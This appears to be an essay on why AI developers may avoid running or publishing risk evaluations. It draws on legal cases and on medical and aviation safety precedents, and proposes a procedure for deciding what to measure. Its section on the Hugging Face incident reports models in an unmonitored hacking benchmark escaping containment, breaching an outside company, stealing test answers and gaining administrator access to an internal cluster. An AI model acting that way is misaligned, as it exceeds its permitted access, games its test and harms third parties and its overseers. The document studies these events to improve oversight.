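VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation". They expect AI companies' lawyers to tone down honest warnings, because such warnings help a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the harm. A company might conclude from this that it should not measure sensitive properties at all.

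At Meta, bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits seem to have been enough to restrict research before any jury had ruled. Employees connected the lawyers' edits with the 2021 leak. Sattizahn says that after the leak, Meta told researchers how to write reports so as to limit the company's risk and made it much harder for teams to share data.

Companies also get into trouble for hiding or ignoring what they find. The Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and YouTube for failing to warn people of dangers they knew about. Tennessee's attorney general similarly told jurors that despite what employees had learned from research, the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. In the Bloomberg Government article, a lawyer and a privacy consultant advise companies to look for risks from the start of a project, because juries can now examine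 how a company designed its product.

A company that studies the harm its product causes and does nothing is clearly in more legal trouble than one that studies the harm and fixes it, or one that never studies it. Fixing the product leaves a company better off in future cases, but its study could still help plaintiffs hurt before the fix. A company that never looked has no such study for plaintiffs to find, though former employees and undercover investigators can still testify against it. So a company that intends to fix whatever it finds has a good legal reason to look, but it may hesitate if millions of people have already used the product.

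I would expect the choice to depend on whether a company's lawyers trust its managers to act.

There is no public sign that an AI company has cancelled a study of its users because of the Meta verdicts. The CNBC report described OpenAI and Anthropic as investing in researchers, and OpenAI published its estimates of users' distress after a family had sued it. The closest thing to a counterexample is a December 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms, and that an economist had left after complaining that the team was drifting towards advocacy. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. That dispute was about publication, came before the verdicts and did not involve injured users.

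This is weak reassurance, because a cancelled study would leave few traces outside the company. Meta's chat messages came out only after years of litigation. Some important research may also never have started. Kate Blocker, quoted in TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, sees "a significant gap in research" on how chatbots affect children's development, although AI companies study their models' behaviour.

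### What a transparency score can't tell

Auditors of AI developers usually have to work from what the companies publish. In the largest comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, although some of the questions and companies had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average for disclosure of risks was 32%.

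The index gives points for disclosure, so that 32% doesn't mean companies tested for about a third of the risks. A company that ran ten risk tests and published three could get the same score as one that ran three and published them all. The first company might know that its model is dangerous, while the second might have no idea. A low score is a good reason to ask a company which tests it ran.

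If companies had to list every test they ran, even without the results, the index could distinguish those that kept their results secret from those that never ran the test.

### The assessment OpenAI promised

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks and assign it a tier from one to three for each. The risks were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

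In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, complained that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for any of its major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. The missing assessment of loss of control attracted the most attention, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a contained testing environment in July.

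OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project responds that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

The complaint establishes that OpenAI didn't publish the tiers, but it can't establish that OpenAI didn't test for loss of control, since the company may have run relevant tests without turning them into a rating. To give a rating, though, a company has to say how bad it thinks a result is, which a reader can't learn from a list of scores.

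The law could also discourage companies from promising such assessments. It lets each developer write much of its own framework, then fines the developer up to $1 million per violation. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, a trivial amount for a company of its size. A company that did worry about the fine could avoid it by making the assessment or by promising fewer in the next version of its framework.

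### What METR saw and the public didn't

Anthropic let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The subject is sensitive because faster progress leaves less time to make models safe. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

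Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a case of withholding, since the measurement exists and outside experts have seen it.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the evidence describes which uses of AI save researchers the most time, publishing it would help others get the speedup that METR was trying to measure. Those details would also be valuable trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction protects the public rather than Anthropic's lead.

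Readers are still much better off than if Anthropic had kept everything to itself. They know METR's conclusion and that the public version omits the strongest evidence for it. They also know that METR judged Anthropic's August risk report to have understated the acceleration, which they could hardly have discovered from the report alone. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning against the withheld evidence.

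### Terms that keep outsiders from testing

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service could discourage honest safety research by outsiders who don't have a company's permission. OpenAI's terms that year, for example, forbade users to bypass protective measures, which testers have to attempt. A company could suspend a tester's account or sue. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these too small and too dependent on the companies' goodwill.

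The companies have such terms because someone trying to get bomb-making instructions from a model types much the same prompts as someone checking whether it would give them. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a safe harbour from lawsuits and suspensions.

Account bans can slow outside tests without stopping them. In late 2023 and early 2024, the artist Reid Southen and Gary Marcus investigated whether Midjourney's image model reproduced film stills. Midjourney banned Southen, but he opened new accounts and the two published their results. A university researcher whose employer requires researchers to follow contracts might have given up.

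In 2021 Facebook, now Meta, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying that their browser tool collected other people's data without consent. One of them, Damon McCoy, later testified against Meta in New Mexico. If he and his colleagues had stopped studying the company, the jury would have heard less independent evidence.

The legal position has changed only a little since 2024, and testers still depend largely on each company's promise not to retaliate. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for researchers who test AI models, partly because it thought the obstacles came more from companies' control of their own platforms than from copyright law. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports and a way to send them to every developer whose models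 might share the flaw.

These terms mean that the developer may be the only one who has tested a property, which makes an unpublished result much harder for anyone else to replace. They don't prove that the property has gone unmeasured, because the developer may have tested it.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

Until April 2025, persuasion was one of four risks OpenAI tracked in its Preparedness Framework. In one test, a model replied to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and human judges compared its replies with human-written ones. Several models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman. Its rules barred it from releasing a model that stayed at high risk after safeguards.

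Under the revised framework, OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion. It tracked only risks whose potential harm was plausible, measurable, new, severe, and either sudden or irreversible. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse of its products.

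That argument is reasonable, because propaganda usually does harm gradually and a high score from judges reading Reddit replies is poor evidence that a model could swing an election. But a rule against political campaigning helps only if OpenAI notices the campaign, and it doesn't measure whether next year's model will be more persuasive. The revision also removed a possible obstacle to releases at a time when models were already scoring near the top of the scale.

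Lack of method is a weak excuse for not measuring persuasion, because others have measured it well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and recorded how their opinions changed. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes that increased persuasiveness tended to reduce accuracy.

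OpenAI's next major system card, for o3 and o4-mini, reported on biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It gave no persuasion rating, though OpenAI may have continued to test persuasion privately. The May 2026 framework covers the subject again, under the name "harmful manipulation." Regulation probably helped to bring it back, since the European code of practice lists the same four risks as the framework. But by September, manipulation was among the risks for which OpenAI had published no tier.

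### Changes to American guidance

The US government has also changed which properties it wants people to measure. WIRED reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's guidance on AI, had sent its research partners a new agreement. The new agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted, and it added "reducing ideological bias" as a priority. In July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

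The administration argued that earlier guidance had pushed developers to build political goals into their models. This argument has some merit, because people disagree about what counts as fair or as misinformation, and an official definition can favour one side. But a developer can measure whether a model rejects more applicants of one race without accepting anyone's view of what to do about it.

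The framework is voluntary, so removing a word from it doesn't stop companies from testing for racial bias. Laws against discrimination also give employers a reason to want the results. The change matters more to an employee who has to justify spending money on such a test and can no longer cite the government's advice.

Withdrawing funding, as happened to American gun researchers, is a more direct form of pressure than changing voluntary guidance, which a company can ignore. A university team that loses its grant usually has to stop. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe free speech, and it cancelled hundreds of grants on this and other subjects.

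The federal government has encouraged other measurements of bias. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and let sellers disclose evaluations as partial evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias that autumn. Using a test it had designed itself, OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed political bias. NIST's AI centre reported in September that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. A developer that wants to please the government now has a reason to measure whether its model favours a political party, but less reason to publish whether the model treats people of different races alike.

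## How evaluation programmes can make uncomfortable measurements

Politicians, lawyers and contract terms can stop a useful test, but some tests are dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company during a test of their hacking ability. Evaluators need to distinguish dangerous tests from those that are only embarrassing, and then either find a safe way to run the dangerous ones or not run them. Hospitals, airlines and AIDS researchers have faced similar problems, with mixed results.

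### The test that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym without the filters that normally block high-risk requests. It meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models reached it anyway, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and took answers to the test from its database. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

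This break-in is the best argument for restraint in AI evaluation, because it harmed a company that had never agreed to take part. If OpenAI had declined to measure hacking ability, it would not have happened. But declining wouldn't have made the models safe, since they had already reached the internet without permission in May, while OpenAI was still training them.

OpenAI also switched off more safeguards than the measurement required. Testers can remove a model's refusals and filters and still monitor what it does. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may overstate what monitoring would have achieved at the time, since OpenAI has since improved it with this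 incident in mind.

The choice of tasks made things worse. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. A model that rarely gives up might look for answers elsewhere when it is given a task that may be impossible.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever an evaluation gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These rules make the measurement slower and more expensive, but they don't prevent it. Running the test with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions would be safer still, since the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure that way. But it might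 hide some of the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Leaks, misreadings and targets

A test can run safely and still produce a dangerous result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) lists many ways true information can do harm. Details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus can be dangerous, but so can an idea without details, or drawing attention to something already public. An evaluator who reports that a model can help with a particular kind of attack may tell an attacker where to start, even if the report contains no instructions.

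People can also use a result against the group it describes. Rennie, Turner and colleagues (2009), in *Conducting Unlinked Anonymous HIV Surveillance in Developing Countries*, cite reports that health officials in Bangladesh passed on the results of HIV surveys among sex workers, and that police and welfare agencies then forced women out of the brothels that had taken part. The women scattered through the city, which disrupted existing HIV prevention work.

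A test loses its value when passing it becomes the goal. The models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test they were taking, and some kept going for days after they had the correct ones, on the false assumption that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. Developers can make a similar mistake less visibly by training a chatbot on the questions of a flattery test. The score will then improve whether or not the chatbot has stopped flattering its users.

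These dangers call for different precautions. The risk of a leak is a reason to limit who sees the details, and the risk of a misreading is a reason to plan the publication carefully. A test that has become a target needs new questions, which the developer shouldn't see beforehand. An evaluator who declines to test because "it could be dangerous" should therefore be able to say which danger they mean.

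### Deaths in childbirth

A doctor whose mistake may have killed a patient has good reason to keep quiet about it. Since 1952, Britain has reviewed mothers' deaths through confidential enquiries that try to remove that reason. *Preventing Maternal Deaths* (Felker and Knight, 2026) describes how the enquiries work today. Staff collect information on every woman who dies during pregnancy or in the year after it, and check their list against national registers of births and deaths, so a hospital can't leave a death out. They request full medical records and post-mortem reports and remove the names. Experts from several professions then compare the care with national guidelines. According to *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths*, these reviewers come from outside the region where the woman died.

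Evidence from Namibia suggests that confidentiality helps programmes make uncomfortable measurements. *Confidential Enquiry into Maternal Deaths in Namibia, 2018–2019* reports that the national committee kept explaining a "no name, no blame" policy to health workers. The committee had medical records for 69 of the 70 deaths it reviewed in 2018–2019, compared with 80 of 119 in 2012–2015. Meanwhile, the reported death rate rose from 62 to 92 per 100,000 live births. Better reporting may explain some or all of that rise, but a minister who judged the programme by the death rate alone might have closed it.

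The British figures are harder to credit to the enquiries. In 1952–1954, 66 women died in England and Wales per 100,000 pregnancies that ended in a birth. The British rate was 10.6 in 2009–2011 but rose to 12.8 by 2022–2024. Antibiotics, blood transfusion and cleaner practice had been lowering the rate quickly since the 1930s, before the enquiries began. Covid explains very little of the recent rise, though mothers are now older and more often obese.

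The enquiries measured differences in death rates that officials might have preferred not to measure. A report in 1980 found that women in poorer areas were more likely to die, and in 2022–2024 the rate in the most deprived areas was still twice that in the least deprived. In 2009–2011, Black women died at three times the rate of white women, and that gap has changed little. A later enquiry, *A national cohort study and confidential enquiry to investigate ethnic disparities*, included members of Black and other minority ethnic groups on its panels, which should make the panels less likely to overlook an explanation or blame the women.

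Inequality has persisted despite forty years of accurate reports about it. *Implementation assessment in confidential enquiry programmes* (Jayakody and Knight, 2019) examined 13 systems for reviewing mothers' deaths around the world. Only five published strategies for carrying out their recommendations, and only two routinely reported what had happened to earlier recommendations. An AI developer that copied the confidentiality of these enquiries could likewise get accurate findings about its model and not act on them.

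### Near misses in the air

American pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach and told their company, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots didn't trust it, because the FAA can also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

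Such reports reveal hazards but can't show how common they are. If the number of reports about a runway doubles, pilots may be making twice as many mistakes there, or they may just be more willing to report them.

METR has proposed something similar for AI. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log cases where their AI agents misbehave, and ideally to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. A neutral body could collect these logs, as NASA does, and warn other developers without naming the company.

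The promise of leniency is harder to copy. A pilot who knows that the FAA will forgive an honest mistake still has a strong reason to avoid one, because it could endanger the pilot too. An AI developer seldom shares the danger it creates. Lawmakers could promise not to use a report against the developer that filed it, but they should be much warier of excusing the harm that the report describes.

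### Testing newborns for HIV without names

In the late 1980s, American health officials needed to know how many women of childbearing age had HIV. They couldn't rely on volunteers, because women who agreed to a test might differ from those who refused. But hospitals already took a few drops of blood from nearly every newborn to check for inherited diseases. Laboratories could remove the names from the leftover blood and test it for HIV antibodies, which babies get from their mothers. Each result would show whether a mother had the virus without identifying her.

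Massachusetts was the first state to do this. *Passing the Test* (Abramson, 1999) reports that New York followed in November 1987, after a group of clinicians and ethicists consulted by its health commissioner unanimously approved. The survey found that as many as 4% of new mothers in some New York neighbourhoods had HIV. The federal version eventually covered 45 states. According to CancerNetwork, it indicated that about 7,000 women with HIV gave birth each year between 1989 and 1993, and that about 2,000 of their babies were infected.

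At first nobody could do much for an infected newborn, so keeping the results anonymous did the babies little harm. Then in February 1994, a trial showed that the drug zidovudine, given to pregnant women and their newborns, could cut transmission by 69%. Treating every infected mother and her newborn would have prevented about 1,400 of the 2,000 yearly infections.

By then the survey had become a political issue. Nettie Mayersohn, a New York assemblywoman, wrote in 1993 that the state "has been using babies for statistical purposes" while denying them treatment. Others compared the survey to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. In March 1995 two congressmen, Gary Ackerman and Tom Coburn, introduced a bill to make states disclose newborns' results, and it won support from both parties. In May the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention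 (CDC) suspended the survey.

Mayersohn's charge was partly wrong. The state couldn't tell any mother her result, because it hadn't kept the names, and any woman could ask for an ordinary test. *How Politics Undermines Good Science*, a 1995 Los Angeles Times editorial, reports that about three-quarters of the babies who tested positive turned out not to be infected. The laboratories also finished their work long after the birth, and the drug had to be started before it. Suspending the survey therefore got nobody treated, and the CDC lost data it had relied on to estimate how many infected women gave birth each year. That estimate had helped the agency judge whether the new treatment was reaching them.

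But the critics were right that something had changed. Researchers who could have offered treatment now needed a better reason not to learn the names, if only for the sake of the mothers. One alternative was to keep the anonymous survey and also urge every pregnant woman to take a named test. New York continued its survey without the $500,000 it had received from the CDC, although one official explained that ending it would not have been "politically astute". In 1997 the state began testing all newborns by name and informing their mothers.

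Britain kept its anonymous surveys, and Rennie and colleagues report that the country had carried out five million tests without a single breach of confidentiality. That record is hard to match when fewer people are tested. In a survey of sex workers in southern Africa, the test tubes carried no names, but a laboratory technician remembered whose blood was in one of them. Two midwives then gave the woman's name to a support organisation, because they thought she needed help.

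Most of these surveys became unnecessary as clinics in many countries began to test nearly all pregnant women and give them the results. *HIV Surveillance Among Pregnant Women Attending Antenatal Clinics* (Dee, Garcia Calleja and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that found few statistical differences between data from the surveys and data from the clinics' routine tests. Since 2013, international guidance has accepted anonymous testing only where ordinary clinic records and other studies can't supply the figures.

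### Protection for people who test AI models

Outsiders who test AI models lack most of the protection that pilots have. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) describes a safe harbour in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company would also promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers whom it, or preferably a neutral reviewer, has approved.

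None of the seven developers they studied offered all of this. Most of the promises covered ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and left out questions such as whether a model would help to build a cyberweapon. OpenAI and Anthropic extended their programmes somewhat after seeing the research. Meta promised to protect security researchers but kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. A researcher can't know before starting how Meta will use that discretion, so a cautious university might still refuse to allow the research.

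However, a company can waive only its own legal claims. If an outside tester's experiment had ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a promise from OpenAI wouldn't have protected the tester from Hugging Face or the police. A company also can't permit a crime, so Britain had to create a legal defence by statute for testing that involves child abuse images.

The European Union has left part of that problem to its members. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably make such images and lack adequate safeguards. According to its introduction, the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming, but this applies only where national law provides a defence.

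### Sensitive data for finding bias

To find out whether its hiring software rejects more applicants of one ethnic origin, an employer has to know, or at least estimate, the applicants' origins. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexuality. These restrictions help protect people from discriminatory uses of their data, but they can also make discrimination harder to detect.

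Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, made a narrow exception for companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring. The 2026 regulation replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the exception to organisations that use those systems and to suppliers and users of other AI. The revision took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

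The exception comes with six conditions. Other data, including artificial or anonymous data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must limit reuse of the data and apply strong security. It must control and document who has access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data. Europe's data protection authorities had asked for limits of this kind, according to the National Law Review.

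The first condition will often rule out real personal data when researchers study a model before release. The experiments on dialect prejudice used pairs of invented or matched texts and didn't need data on anyone's ethnic origin. Real data matter more after release, when an employer wants to know what happened to actual applicants.

Two of the other conditions may make results harder to check. An outside auditor seems to count as another party, so the auditor might have to submit questions to the company and receive only totals. If the bias returns after an update, the company may have deleted the data that would help to show it, and have to collect them again. These drawbacks are reasonable to accept for the sake of people's privacy, but the company should plan for them before it starts.

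Article 4a also says that it creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk group. For many high-risk systems, the duties don't begin until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, an employer that doesn't want to look for bias has lost a legal excuse, but the AI Act doesn't require it to look.

### Showing more to some readers than to others

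Some results are too dangerous to publish in full but too important for the developer to keep private. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example, because METR saw evidence that the public version leaves out.

After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions, except where noted.

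Every redacted evaluation report should include an outside investigator's assessment of the redactions, because readers can't judge them for themselves. The assessment is only useful if the investigator is free to report unfavourable findings, as METR was when it criticised Anthropic's risk report.

In both cases the company still decided whom to let in, for how long and on what terms. METR cannot subpoena evidence, as the US National Transportation Safety Board can when it investigates air crashes, so a company that expects a damning report can refuse the visit. Voluntary access will therefore tend to produce reports on the companies with the least to fear from them.

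### Six questions to ask before a test

The procedure below is new and combines these precedents with the earlier evidence. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

1. Would any plausible result change what somebody does? Write down in advance which results would lead to which actions.
2. Could the test itself do harm, including to people who never agreed to it? Look for a safer version that answers the same question.
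3. Who must see the result, and how much detail does each of them need?
4. Whom could a misreading of the result hurt?
5. If the decision is not to test, what goes on record?
6. On what date, or after what event, will somebody reconsider?

For most tests, these questions would take a few minutes to answer. The first follows from Good's theorem, since information that can't change any decision has no value for making one. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a company can say that nothing it might learn about its chatbot would change the release, so there is no point in looking. That answer should go on record too, because a regulator would want to see it. Basic research also needs some leeway, since an early study of models' statements about their own experience may only help somebody design a better study.

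The second question would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI believed its test was isolated, so its staff could honestly have answered that outsiders were safe. They also needed to ask what would happen if the isolation failed and who would notice.

A record of a decision not to measure a property can be one paragraph long. It should name the property, the person who decided and the main reason, such as danger, law, cost or the lack of a good method. The reason determines what could make the decision out of date. A legal obstacle disappears when the law changes, and better containment may remove a danger.

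Company lawyers will dislike these records, because a note reading "we considered whether the product harms teenagers and decided not to check" would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. A company might respond by making sure that nobody raises the subject. One remedy is to let companies file the notes with a neutral body, with a legal promise that plaintiffs can't use them, while leaving companies fully liable for the harm itself. Courts or regulators could also treat a missing note as worse than an honest one.

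The person who decides whether to make a measurement shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch date. New York's health commissioner sought outside advice before the HIV survey began, and a developer could do the same for its few hardest cases.

### Does a companion chatbot make teenagers dependent?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and many of its users are between 13 and 17. The company wants to know whether the chatbot makes them more dependent. It can't tell from its usage records, because heavy use may be a cause or a result of loneliness, as in OpenAI's study with MIT.

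A randomised trial could do better. The company would recruit teenagers who already use the chatbot, then give half of them the ordinary version and half a gentler one that never starts a conversation, never pleads with a user to stay and closes at bedtime. After three months, researchers would ask everyone whether they had tried and failed to cut down, and whether they had given up sleep or time with friends.

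The company should decide what it will do before it sees any data. Suppose it considers a difference of three percentage points important, such as 10% of teenagers dependent on the ordinary version and 7% on the gentler one. Among a million teenage users, that difference would be 30,000 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial needs about 1,350 teenagers in each group. The margin of error would then be about two percentage points.

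The company could commit itself to these rules:

| Difference in dependence, with its margin of error | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Clearly above zero | Give every user under 18 the gentler version |
| Could be zero, but clearly below three points | Keep the ordinary version |
| Could be either zero or three points | Extend the trial |

The trial measures the effect of certain features but doesn't show whether teenagers would be better off with no companion chatbot. To learn that, researchers would have to take the chatbot away from some teenagers who are attached to it, which could distress them, or give it to some who have never used it, which is hard to justify if the company suspects it is harmful.

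The trial seems fairly safe. Teenagers given the ordinary version get what they would have had anyway, and the evidence on suicide screening suggests that a few plain questions do most people no harm. Asking monthly is wiser than asking several times a day, because repeated questions upset some people who are already at risk. An outside board should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial. The company could also start by testing the chatbot on programs that imitate lonely teenagers and counting how often it discourages them from leaving. That test can't hurt anyone, but it shows only how the chatbot behaves, not what happens to a real teenager.

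Anonymity would encourage honest answers, but the history of the newborn survey is a reason to avoid it. If a girl writes that she plans to kill herself, researchers should be able to find her so that somebody can help. They could keep names separate from answers and let only an on-call clinician connect the two when an answer suggests immediate danger. The teenagers would have to know this from the start. Some will hold back as a result, so the trial will miss some of the worst cases.

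Requiring parents' permission creates a similar gap. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents can't ask them to sign a form, and they may be among the most dependent users. The company can at least compare how much time participants and other teenage users spend on the chatbot, without looking at anyone's conversations. If participants use it much less, the trial probably understates the problem.

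Different people need to see different parts of the result.

| Reader | What they see |
| --- | --- |
| On-call clinician | Named answers that suggest immediate danger |
| Researchers, inside and outside the company | All answers, without names |
| Regulator | The full report, including which features increased dependence most |
| Public | Methods, results for each group, the company's decision and a statement of what is missing |

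The third row contains the information hazard. A ranking of the features that best keep lonely teenagers talking would help regulators, but a less scrupulous company could use it to design its own product. The outside researchers should state whether anything withheld from the public would change the published conclusions. Parents could then trust the published result without seeing the ranking.

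Misreading the results could do harm in either direction. If newspapers report that chatbots make teenagers addicts, some parents will confiscate the phone of a child who has few other people to talk to. The results could just as easily give false reassurance. Suppose a fifth of users are very lonely, and the ordinary version raises dependence among them by 10 percentage points but lowers it among everyone else by 2.5. The average effect is then zero. With 1,350 teenagers in each group, about 270 in each would be very lonely. That is enough for a margin of error of about six points, so the trial could reveal the harm if the researchers plan to look for it. They should ask some teenagers who rely on the chatbot to read the report before publication, much as the enquiry into ethnic disparities involved people from the groups it studied.

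The company may still decide against the trial. Its managers might say they lack a good measure of dependence, or its lawyers might fear that a bad result would help the families of past users sue. The company should record both reasons in the note, though perhaps the second only in the copy for the neutral body. It should reconsider after six months, or sooner if it releases a more engaging model, if somebody reports a serious harm, or if another company publishes a trial with a usable measure, since the lack of a method would then no longer be a reason to refuse.
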